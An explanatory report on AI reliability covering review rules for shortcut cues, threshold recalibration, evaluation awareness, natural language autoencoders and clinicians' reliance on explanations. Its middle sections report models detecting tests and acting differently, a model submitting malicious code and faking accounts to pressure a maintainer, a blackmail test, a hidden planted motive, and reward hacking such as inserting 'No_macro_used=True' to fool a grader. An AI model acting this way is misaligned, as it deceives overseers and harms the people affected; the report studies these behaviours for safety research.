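Once developers know that a model uses a cue, they can send cases for review because of the cue, whatever the score. The right rule depends on how the cue affects the output:

- If a cue can cause a particular answer when it is present, the clinic should check that answer in cases with the cue. For the melanoma classifier, this means negative results on photographs with a plaster.
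- If a model relies on a cue to detect disease, the dangerous cases are those where the cue is missing. For the chest X-rays, a doctor should check negative results for patients without a tube.
- If a change in equipment or software alters the cue, the operator may have to refuse all the affected inputs until someone has tested them. A factory could do this after a software update that removes the fine grain its inspection model relies on.

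These rules need a reliable way to detect the cue, such as hospital records or a second classifier. If that classifier misses 10% of plasters, the photographs containing them won't get the extra check.

| | Score threshold | Rule based on a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| What it requires | Answers labelled right or wrong | Evidence that the cue changes outputs, and a way to detect it |
| Errors it can catch | Low-scoring errors, whatever their cause | Errors involving the cue, even with high scores |
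| Errors it misses | High-scoring errors | Errors with other causes |

Combining the two makes sense when a known shortcut causes errors that get high scores. Suppose the 860 accepted answers in the changed example are readings of scans, and 100 of the scans have a marker that misleads the model. If 70 of those 100 readings are wrong, reviewing them leaves 760 accepted readings with 70 errors, so 90.8% are right. The extra review is worthwhile when 70L exceeds 100c. It probably isn't worthwhile for a cue that stands out in relevance maps but causes few errors.

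The hospital should apply the shortcut rule first and then set the score threshold using only the remaining cases, since the threshold will apply only to those. If the score still works well for ranking the cases with the cue, setting a stricter threshold for them may take less work than reviewing them all. Jones and colleagues didn't test such rules, so the hospital should measure how many errors its own rule catches.

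### When to recalibrate

A model update should trigger recalibration even if the new version is better. *Beyond overall accuracy*, a review of AI for tuberculosis screening, describes an update that raised the median score from 0.35 to 0.61. At the old threshold, the share of people without tuberculosis whom the software correctly cleared fell from 45.8% to 23.1%. Retraining a model to remove a shortcut is also an update, and it may make a rule based on that shortcut unnecessary.

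A threshold may also need to change when the data comes from a new source. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, the AI flagged nearly a third fewer mammograms when each type of machine had its own threshold. New users may also ask different kinds of questions, and probes often transfer poorly between tasks. A company that opens an internal chatbot to the public should therefore collect and label some of the public's questions before it reuses the old threshold.

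*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of Google's mammography AI at 12 British sites, where it ran without affecting patients' care. The researchers had set its thresholds using images from about eight years earlier. In the first two weeks, the AI would have recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. It was too early to know which women had cancer, but the researchers changed the thresholds because of these recall rates. The AI's rates then fell to 6.7% and 10%.

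Other warning signs that can be tracked without knowing the correct answers include a change in the typical score or in the share of cases that a conformal check rejects. Shashikumar and colleagues suggest using the share of indeterminate cases to trigger an update. But to measure the error rate among accepted answers, someone has to check a random sample of them. In the 1,000-answer example, a sample of 200 would contain about 20 errors before the change and 33 after it, which is a clear difference. A sample of 50 would contain about 5 and 8, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

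A new threshold is enough only if the score still ranks cases well. The score still ranked them well in the British study, where AUROC stayed at 0.98. In the 1,000-answer example, the ranking had become worse, because the share of wrong answers flagged fell from 60% to 30% while the share of right answers flagged stayed at 10%. A stricter threshold would catch more errors, but it would also send many more right answers for review. The company would need a better score or a rule based on whatever had changed.

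## Judging whether good behaviour in tests will continue in use

A score threshold works only if later cases resemble the ones used to set it. A general-purpose language model may also recognise a test and behave differently elsewhere. Suppose a developer gives a model 1,000 chances to delete files it shouldn't touch, and it never does. If the model behaves the same everywhere, the developer can be 95% confident that it would delete them less than about 0.3% of the time. But if it recognised 900 of the tests and is careful only when it recognises one, only the other 100 are evidence of how it will behave in use, and the upper limit on the deletion rate rises to about 3%.

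Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested *evaluation awareness*. It can work like a shortcut, because signs of a test predict which behaviour developers want to see but are missing in use.

### How often models recognise tests

The UK AI Security Institute tests leading models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as intended). AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) relays a similar finding from OpenAI and advises developers to use realistic data and tool responses, because inconsistencies can reveal that a model is being tested.

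Researchers often learn that a model suspects it is being tested from the reasoning it writes before it answers, but this source is becoming less dependable. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

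A model can also mistake reality for a test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes a cybersecurity test in July 2026 in which Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The attempt caused no real-world harm. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created the test in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

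Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour is harder to interpret, because a model that behaves well after recognising a test might have done so only because it recognised the test, or might have behaved well anyway.

### Turning activations into text

A probe could look for evaluation awareness, but only if someone had thought to train it for that. A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) describes activations in ordinary text without anyone specifying what to look for. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, explain Anthropic's version, which works in four steps:

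1. The model under study reads some text, and the researchers record its activations at one token in one layer.
2. A copy of the model, the *verbaliser*, receives these activations in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes a description of them.
3. A second copy, the *reconstructor*, receives only the description and tries to reproduce the activations.
4. Training adjusts the reconstructor to bring its numbers closer to the originals. It also makes the verbaliser more likely to write descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions.

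The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h is the list of original activations, ĥ is the reconstruction, and h̄ is the average of the activations over many texts. If always guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructions give 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. The NLAs in the study reached 0.6 to 0.8.

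A description that leaves out something important should make the activations harder to rebuild. But the training doesn't directly reward true or readable descriptions, so the two copies could develop a private code. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the reconstructions improved. The researchers then added a first stage in which the verbaliser learned from summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which kept the text readable. When they reworded the finished descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French, the FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information was in the descriptions' ordinary meaning.

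The summaries used in the first stage came from prompting Opus 4.5 to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" as it read each text. The verbaliser therefore starts from another model's guesses, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

### Unspoken suspicion in Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, Claude learns that an engineer called Kyle is about to replace it and is having an affair. In one transcript, Claude chose not to blackmail him and never mentioned a test in its written reasoning, but an NLA description of its activations read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

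To measure how common this was, the researchers took 50 random tokens from each response and had an AI grader read the 50 descriptions. They counted a transcript as aware if even one description indicated a test. The grader agreed with 97% of the judgements two of the researchers had made by hand.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports signs that Claude was aware of being tested in 16% of tests for destructive actions while coding, although it never voiced suspicion in those tests. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and under 1% in ordinary conversations on claude.ai. Of 16 kinds of test, 10 had rates above 5%, and in 7 of those 10 Claude never voiced suspicion.

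These percentages depend heavily on the number of tokens sampled, which was 50. If one description in 1,000 mentions a test by mistake, the method will wrongly flag about 5% of transcripts (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). It can also miss real suspicion. If only 20 of a response's 4,000 tokens show signs of it, a sample of 50 will include at least one of them about 22% of the time. This may be why the NLA descriptions indicated less awareness in the blackmail test than Claude's written reasoning did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise using the measure only to compare tests or conditions.

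### Checking the measure of awareness

Nobody can directly observe whether a model suspects it is being tested, so the researchers checked whether their measure changed when it should. They first compared tests with real use. Two of 50 transcripts from real coding sessions showed signs of this suspicion, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

For the second check, the researchers *steered* the model, which means adding a chosen direction to its activations as it runs. They found the direction by comparing the model's activations on two matched prompts, only one of which said that the model was being tested. Adding the direction raised measured awareness on all six tests they tried, and subtracting it lowered measured awareness on all six.

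They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven tests to sound more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in a lab and wanted to identify it. Measured awareness did not rise on any of the tests, though several of the falls were small enough to be due to chance.

The results support the measure, but each has a weakness. The steering result may partly be an artefact of the method, because the verbaliser reads activations that the researchers have just altered. The other two results are also consistent with a model that registers test-like wording without drawing any conclusion from it. Some of the SWE-bench descriptions named the benchmark, but a model can recognise a famous set of coding problems without suspecting a safety test.

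### Whether awareness changes behaviour

Evaluation awareness undermines a test only if it changes what the model does. To check this with steering, researchers can subtract the awareness direction, repeat the test and count the harmful actions. If harmful actions become more common, the model's original good behaviour probably depended on recognising the test. If they don't, the original result offers some reassurance, provided the subtraction removed the awareness. Researchers should also subtract random directions of the same size for comparison, since any disturbance might make a model behave worse.

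In 2025 Lindsey's team at Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 to reduce its awareness of being evaluated. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), a post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, uses this work as its motivating example. The Opus 4.6 audit applied the method to nine alignment tests. On six of them, the model showed almost no awareness even without steering. On the other three, stronger steering steadily reduced the signs of awareness, both those the model put into words and those it did not.

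It is still unclear whether newer models' good behaviour in tests will continue in use. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree about why newer models did better. The newer models may have been trained better, or they may have recognised that they were being tested. Someone deciding whether to let a new model work unsupervised would need to know which, because only better training gives a reason to expect the improvement to continue outside tests.

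### Tracing odd behaviour to its cause

NLA findings are easier to believe when they lead to something that other methods can confirm. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case the answer was in Russian, and the NLA descriptions had mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any. The prompt mentioned vodka, but replacing "vodka" with "champagne" didn't change the language of the answer. The researchers suspected that in some training examples, someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

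In another case, Claude used a tool to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool, and an attribution graph supported this. Deception also appeared in some descriptions, but only at the token where Claude gave its answer. The researchers took this as a sign that the model had registered the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive.

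The researchers also tested whether editing a description could change behaviour. They asked Claude for a random odd number while the system prompt indicated a reward for even ones, and it nearly always gave an even number. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, used the reconstructor to turn the original and edited descriptions into activations, and added the difference to Claude's own activations. This produced more odd answers than adding a random direction did. The result is good evidence that the description captured something Claude was using, although the original behaviour was fragile and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

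### Finding a hidden motive

Anthropic also tested NLAs on a model with a known hidden motive. Its researchers had trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents about an invented academic study. The study listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. For example, reward models supposedly gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the Haiku model to act on 47 of these biases while concealing why.

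An AI agent then investigated the model, and won if it discovered that the model knew it was exploiting errors in the scoring. Without access to the training data, agents won 12% to 15% of the time with NLAs and less than 3% with other interpretability tools.

This is a clear improvement, but an audit that finds nothing is still weak evidence that a model has no hidden motive. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the model has one, and that an audit would find it 14% of the time and never raise a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance falls only to 46% (0.5 × 0.86 / (0.5 × 0.86 + 0.5)).

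The researchers had two further advantages. They applied the NLA to a layer where earlier research had found a related feature, and the output of NLAs trained on a later layer never mentioned reward models. They had also planted the motive, so they could tell when an agent was right. When agents could search just the first-stage training data, they often found the invented study almost immediately and NLAs gave them no benefit, so a developer with that data should probably search it first.

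### Invented details and high costs

NLA descriptions often contain false statements. One mentioned the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was nowhere in the text. Another named a particular book of Korean royal records when the text was about such records but didn't mention that book. General themes were more reliable than details, and statements that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. The rate of false statements stayed about the same throughout training.

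An auditor can catch these errors by checking the text the model read, but a false statement about the model's suspicions or plans is much harder to catch. The verbaliser is a language model, so it might infer a plausible motive that the activations don't contain. A probe has less scope for this kind of error. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use NLAs mainly to suggest explanations, which they then test by other means.

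The compute they need also limits their use. The verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each token it describes, so covering a transcript of 10,000 tokens would take about five million. The researchers consider much longer transcripts impractical. A probe needs far less compute, so it is better suited to watching every step of a long task.

### Passing a test without solving the task

In *reward hacking*, a model earns a reward without doing what its developers wanted, for instance by copying an answer key. The model's score then overstates its ability. Goodfire tested three leading open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) on three benchmarks for AI agents. Its paper *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts, depending on the model and benchmark.

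Goodfire compared a model's average activations on simple, artificial coding examples and found a direction that accompanies reward hacking. To see what the direction represented, the researchers looked for ordinary texts that activated it strongly. One was about manufacturers designing computers to do well on speed tests without being fast in normal use. Probes for this direction detected cases of reward hacking that an AI monitor missed when it read the model's written reasoning, and also worked on data unlike their training examples.

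In Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos Preview, the model had to complete a task without macros, which are stored sequences of commands. It used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its script, so a grader who looked only for that line would have passed the work. NLA descriptions suggested that the model was trying to mislead whoever graded it, although its written output contained no such reasoning.

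Suppose a model passes 80 of 100 benchmark tasks. A probe flags 30 of the passes for possible copying, and reviewers find that the model copied the answer in 24 of them. The developer should credit the model with at most 56 solved tasks, since the probe may have missed other copying. The probe's score alone wouldn't justify removing all 30 flagged passes.

A model can reason about hidden tests and still write a correct solution. Goodfire's examples include such reasoning, so its figures of 50% to 96% don't mean that the models failed that share of tasks. A baseline that uses only the models' outputs would help, because a simple program might detect obvious cheating, such as a solution identical to the published one.

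Goodfire sells tools for inspecting models, so it has a commercial interest in these results. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with the company about an acquisition or partnership. A buyer should test the probes on its own tasks and ask how often they flag honest work.

### The laboratories' change of priorities

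Some laboratories once hoped to go well beyond monitors and explain how a whole model works. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote of a "tantalizing possibility" that researchers would understand the inner workings of AI systems before the systems became overwhelmingly powerful. Explaining the whole model would be especially valuable for models that recognise tests, because the explanation could cover situations that no test reproduces convincingly.

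In December 2025 Google DeepMind's team announced that it was moving from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to "pragmatic interpretability". It now picks problems that it considers important for making advanced AI go well and that its skills give it an advantage in solving, and it measures its progress with experiments.

Anthropic's team described a similar change on 3 December 2026. According to Lindsey, the team now focuses on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including monitoring for misaligned behaviour that models don't put into words. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but turning activations into text is proving workable. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools in production, but the team says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence.

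Others think the field is giving up on fuller understanding too soon. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, argues that researchers were wrong to conclude that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. In one well-known example, a neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata attributes most such cases to poor tools, flaws in older network designs, and neurons that gradually come to respond to related things. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself".

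Cammarata's team examined the positive and negative activations of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B separately. They estimate that about 90% of these activations have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in an older model. Cammarata calls the new view a working hypothesis and notes that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and how weak an activation to include.

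If Cammarata is right, researchers can study neurons directly, without first training a sparse autoencoder to separate the concepts. They would still have to work out how the neurons combine. In the melanoma audit, labelling every neuron in a layer wasn't enough to stop a red tint from changing the diagnoses. Similarly, behaviour that appears only outside tests might depend on a few neurons nobody understands, or on an unexpected combination of neurons that each seem well understood.

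## Whether explanations help people rely on a model correctly

An auditor's discovery that a model relies on a shortcut helps only if someone acts on it. Often that person is a doctor with a patient waiting, who sees the model's answer and perhaps an explanation beside it. A good explanation should reduce both *over-reliance*, which means following the model when it is wrong, and *under-reliance*, which means rejecting it when it is right.

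### Measuring reliance

Experiments usually compare people working alone, people who see a model's answers, and people who also see explanations. Here is an invented result for 100 cases, of which the model gets 80 right:

| Correct decisions | Alone | With the model | With the model and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right (80 cases) | 64 | 72 | 76 |
| Model wrong (20 cases) | 16 | 10 | 6 |
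| Total | 80 | 82 | 82 |

The explanations led people to follow the model more often both when it was right and when it was wrong, and the two effects cancelled out in the totals. At a hospital where the model is right on only 60 of 100 cases, people who followed it at the same rates would make 74 correct decisions without explanations and 69 with them.

Researchers therefore need to report the two rows separately and include cases where the model is wrong. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only correct advice, so any explanation that increased people's trust would have looked helpful.

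*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The least experienced group rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced group rated 82% correctly when it was right and 46% when it was wrong.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found signs that physicians relied too little on a language model. The study included 50 physicians and gave some of them access to the model. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, those with access scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without access.

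### Readable models and unusual cases

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people spot a model's mistakes more easily when they can see its rules. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model used either two features or eight, and people saw either its full formula or only its prediction. All versions of the model gave the same prediction for nearly every apartment, so differences in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

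People who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict, but they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model without its formula. On typical apartments, everyone would have done better by copying the model's predictions.

The researchers also included a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its price was far too high. In the first two experiments, people who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The researchers suspected that the extra numbers distracted people who saw the formula from the apartment's odd layout. In the fourth experiment, a message pointing out the layout improved people's estimates, and seeing the formula no longer made a clear difference.

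Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had designed the odd apartment by reading the formula and noticing its large value for bathrooms. The formula therefore helped someone looking for failures in advance, but not people pricing one apartment after another.

### Explanations that make people agree

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out a problem with earlier experiments. Explanations had improved people's accuracy, but the model alone had done better than the people using it. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people scored 51% alone and 75% with the model, which scored 87% by itself. Anything that made people agree with that model more often would have raised their scores, even if it didn't help them judge when the model was right.

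Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which people and the model were about equally accurate. Their 1,626 participants judged beer reviews, judged book reviews or answered law-school admission questions. On beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and the model 84%. People who saw the model's answer and its confidence scored 89%, and those who also saw the words that most influenced the answer scored 88%. Adding explanations made no significant difference on any of the three tasks.

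On beer reviews and law questions, explanations raised accuracy when the model was right and lowered it when the model was wrong, as in the invented example. On book reviews, however, explanations raised accuracy by 5% when the model was wrong. Most people could judge those reviews correctly without help, so they may have noticed the model's mistakes and learned to ignore it.

The researchers also tried showing arguments for both answers when the model was unsure. People then agreed with its uncertain answers less often. But doubting an answer isn't enough if the person can't work out the right one, and their overall accuracy didn't clearly improve.

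### Clinicians with a biased model

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether relevance maps would protect clinicians from a model that used a shortcut. They asked 457 clinicians to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused patients' breathing problems. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows the change in percentage points when they saw a model's predictions:

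| Model | Predictions only | Predictions and relevance maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Deliberately biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

One biased model rated pneumonia as highly likely in anyone aged 80 or over. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the maps highlighted irrelevant signs such as low bone density. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the researchers had made the problem obvious and expected clinicians to notice it.

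The maps recovered only 2.3 of the 11.3 points, and this could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The interval is consistent with a useful benefit, but not with one large enough to cancel the harm. The study used an online survey, and clinicians with more training in reading such maps might do better.

### Trials with language models

Language models can explain their answers in words, which a doctor may find easier to assess than a coloured overlay. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, had 101 radiologists diagnose 20 cases each. One group worked without AI, and the others saw GPT-4's advice in one of three formats:

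| Advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Right diagnoses followed | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 65% (first choice) | 2.5 points | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether the explanation was also correct. Only the 12.2-point gain was statistically significant. Step-by-step reasoning also outperformed the plain diagnosis by 7.2 points.

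Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify errors. Their figures support this compared with the ranked list, but not compared with the plain diagnosis, because radiologists followed wrong advice about equally often whether they saw the reasoning or the plain diagnosis. Part of the gain probably came from better advice, because GPT-4 was right on one more case when it reasoned step by step. The advantage remained when the researchers adjusted for this statistically, but disappeared when they kept only cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, though this left out cases where the advice might have mattered most.

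A language model's explanation can also be convincing without being informative. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues in which longer explanations made 301 people more confident in a model's answers but no better at telling which were right.

General training in AI doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had each taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Those who received ChatGPT-4o's advice with errors planted in three of six cases scored 14 points lower, after adjustment, than those who received advice without the errors. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether the bad advice was worse than none.

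A specific warning has worked better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training saw advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with serious errors in three of six cases. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light and an accuracy rating averaged from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial cannot separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light. Such warnings may also help less when errors are rarer than in this trial. Because the ratings came from other models, a hospital could copy this method without access to activations.

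Showing people a model's uncertainty does not always help them rely on it correctly. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians who saw where a model was uncertain gave it higher trust scores (3.8 out of 5 instead of 3.2) and reviewed its work faster. These changes are improvements only if the extra trust went to correct outputs.

### Results across hundreds of experiments

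*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of over 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), by the same team, covers 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but where researchers had also tested the AI alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two.

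In the 2026 analysis, people gained more from AI when it explained its answers. Explanations that only made people agree with the AI more often would produce the same result whenever the AI is better than the person, so the finding may be compatible with the experiments by Bansal and colleagues despite the apparent conflict. Vaccaro and colleagues also warn that studies with explanations may differ in other ways from studies without them.

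### Making advice easier to check

Defenders of explanations reply that many experiments tested explanations that don't make answers easier to check. Checking takes effort, and people may reasonably skip it if the explanation doesn't reduce that effort. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, cite this effort as one reason for poor results. They draw on research by Vasconcelos and colleagues, who argue that explanations can reduce over-reliance. For example, if a model warns that two drugs interact and quotes the relevant line of a drug's label, a doctor can check the claim in seconds. But a doctor given a relevance map that highlights a lung still has to make the whole diagnosis again.

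Explanations may also suit logic questions, because a reader can check each step. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that a language model's explanations helped people more on law-school questions than probabilities or expert-written explanations did. The model's explanations also helped people most in recovering from the AI's errors. Bansal and colleagues had found no benefit from expert-written explanations on similar questions. The 2026 study concludes that the best kind of support depends on the task.

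Another option is to check the explanation before showing it. *Believing without Seeing* (2025) gave people scores for the quality of a model's explanations of pictures. On one dataset, the best version raised their accuracy by 11.1% and reduced over-reliance by 15.4%, compared with explanations alone.

Designers can also make people commit to a judgement before they see the advice. This is a *cognitive forcing function*, a step that makes people think before accepting an answer. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues in which such steps reduced over-reliance. In the third apartment experiment, people priced every apartment before they saw the model, and seeing its formula no longer made them worse at correcting its mistakes. That experiment differed from the first two in other ways, so pricing the apartments first may not be the cause.

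Making a first judgement may also leave people too reluctant to change their minds. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions helped doctors who had not yet formed a hypothesis but hardly helped those who had. Asking for a first judgement therefore makes most sense where over-reliance is a greater danger than under-reliance.

### Telling people where a model fails

Developers can tell people which kinds of cases a model gets wrong instead of explaining each answer. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested this with 225 people who detected fake reviews or classified satellite images or birds. Everyone with AI help learned that the AI was 90% accurate overall. One group of participants also saw a note whenever a case was one of two kinds on which the AI did much worse. The note gave the AI's accuracy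 on that kind of case.

The notes could improve accuracy because people corrected more of the AI's mistakes in the groups where it was weak and relied on it more elsewhere. The benefit varied, since a note helps little if the mistake is already obvious or if the person can't find the right answer.

Mozannar and colleagues automated the search for such groups. Their method looks for clusters of similar cases where people rely on the AI too much or too little, and a language model describes each cluster. People study these descriptions before they start work. This training raised accuracy by 5.2% when people looked for traffic lights in noisy pictures, but it had no effect on multiple-choice exam questions. Showing recommendations without the training made people do worse on the exam questions.

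People also have to learn correctly where the AI is weak. In an earlier study by the same team, participants examined examples and described the AI's weak areas themselves. Only half did so accurately, and that half performed significantly better than the rest.

### Three ways to use the same finding

Suppose an audit shows that a hospital's model overstates the chance of pneumonia in patients over 80. The hospital can show a relevance map with every prediction, teach doctors about the problem, or set an exclusion rule that hides the pneumonia prediction for these patients.

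| Approach | What has to go right | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Explain each case | The doctor notices the problem, understands it and overrides the model every time | Maps did little to protect clinicians from a biased model; step-by-step reasoning has helped in one trial |
| Teach the condition in advance | The doctor remembers the condition, recognises it and can manage without the model | Helped on traffic lights, but not on exam questions |
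| Exclude the cases | The hospital can detect the condition, and doctors do better without the prediction | Indirect |

When software can detect a known and serious failure, the evidence favours hiding the model's predictions and maps. Based on the figures from Jabbour and colleagues, hiding them would raise clinicians' accuracy by 9.1 percentage points where the model is biased and lower it by 4.4 points where it works normally, assuming that clinicians without advice would match their original 73%. As a rough estimate, hiding them would therefore improve overall accuracy if the bias affected more than about a third of the hidden predictions (4.4 / 13.5).

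The 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues offers some further support, because combinations of people and AI did better when they divided the work. But they often divided the parts of a task rather than the patients, and dividing the work may not have caused the better results.

When the model is still useful for many of the affected patients, showing a warning only in those cases may be better than hiding its predictions. The apartment message, the notes about weak groups and the traffic light all worked roughly this way, and none required people to infer the problem from an explanation. Teaching is more suitable for conditions that a doctor can recognise but software can't, such as a patient who seems confused about their symptoms.

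Exclusions and warnings can also make people trust the remaining predictions more, as happened with the notes about weak groups. That helps if the audit found the main failures, but doctors may be less likely to catch any it missed. A hospital could test for this by planting a few errors of a different kind in simulated cases and comparing how often doctors catch them with and without the exclusion rule.

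## Learning from a model instead of using it, or in order to use it well

Explanations, warnings and exclusion rules apply when a model is in use and people decide when to follow it. The alternative is microscope AI, in which people inspect a trained model and act on what they learn without deploying the model.

### The microscope proposal

In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Hubinger (2019) described the idea of learning from a model instead of using it, while reporting the opinions of Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI. In Hubinger's example, an ordinary user of Google Translate gets a translation, but a microscope for examining the model would give people access to everything it had learned about languages.

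The main argument for the proposal is safety. A capable model might choose its outputs for their effects on people, for example by giving advice that leads them to grant it more access. If nobody acts on its outputs, it can't influence anyone this way, whatever its goals are. Developers then have to check only what they learned from the model, which they can often do without it, and not whether its good behaviour in tests will continue in use. For example, if a network seems to have found a new sign of lung disease, radiologists can look for the sign in new patients and see who turns out to be ill.

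The argument is incomplete, because people also get information from the model when they inspect it. Hubinger says that auditing a model could catch many problems as long as the model isn't actively trying to deceive the tools, and the same condition applies when people study a model instead of using it. The developer also has to make sure nobody deploys the model later, when using it would be easier than studying it.

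Learning from a model this way also has practical difficulties. Olah believed that researchers could translate a whole network into something like computer code, but that the code might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of a large operating system. He expected a network's concepts to become clearer as models approached human ability, then increasingly alien as models surpassed it. People would have the most to learn from examining the models that surpass human ability.

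People who learn a lot from a model may still do worse than people who simply use it. Olah agreed that microscopes were unlikely to be competitive, though he thought a group with a large lead over its rivals might be able to rely on them for some time. He ranked microscopes last of four ways interpretability could make AI safer, and ranked auditing models before deployment first.

### Four grandmasters and AlphaZero

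AlphaZero, a DeepMind system, learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero's activations for ideas that people don't use. They then tried to teach these ideas to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

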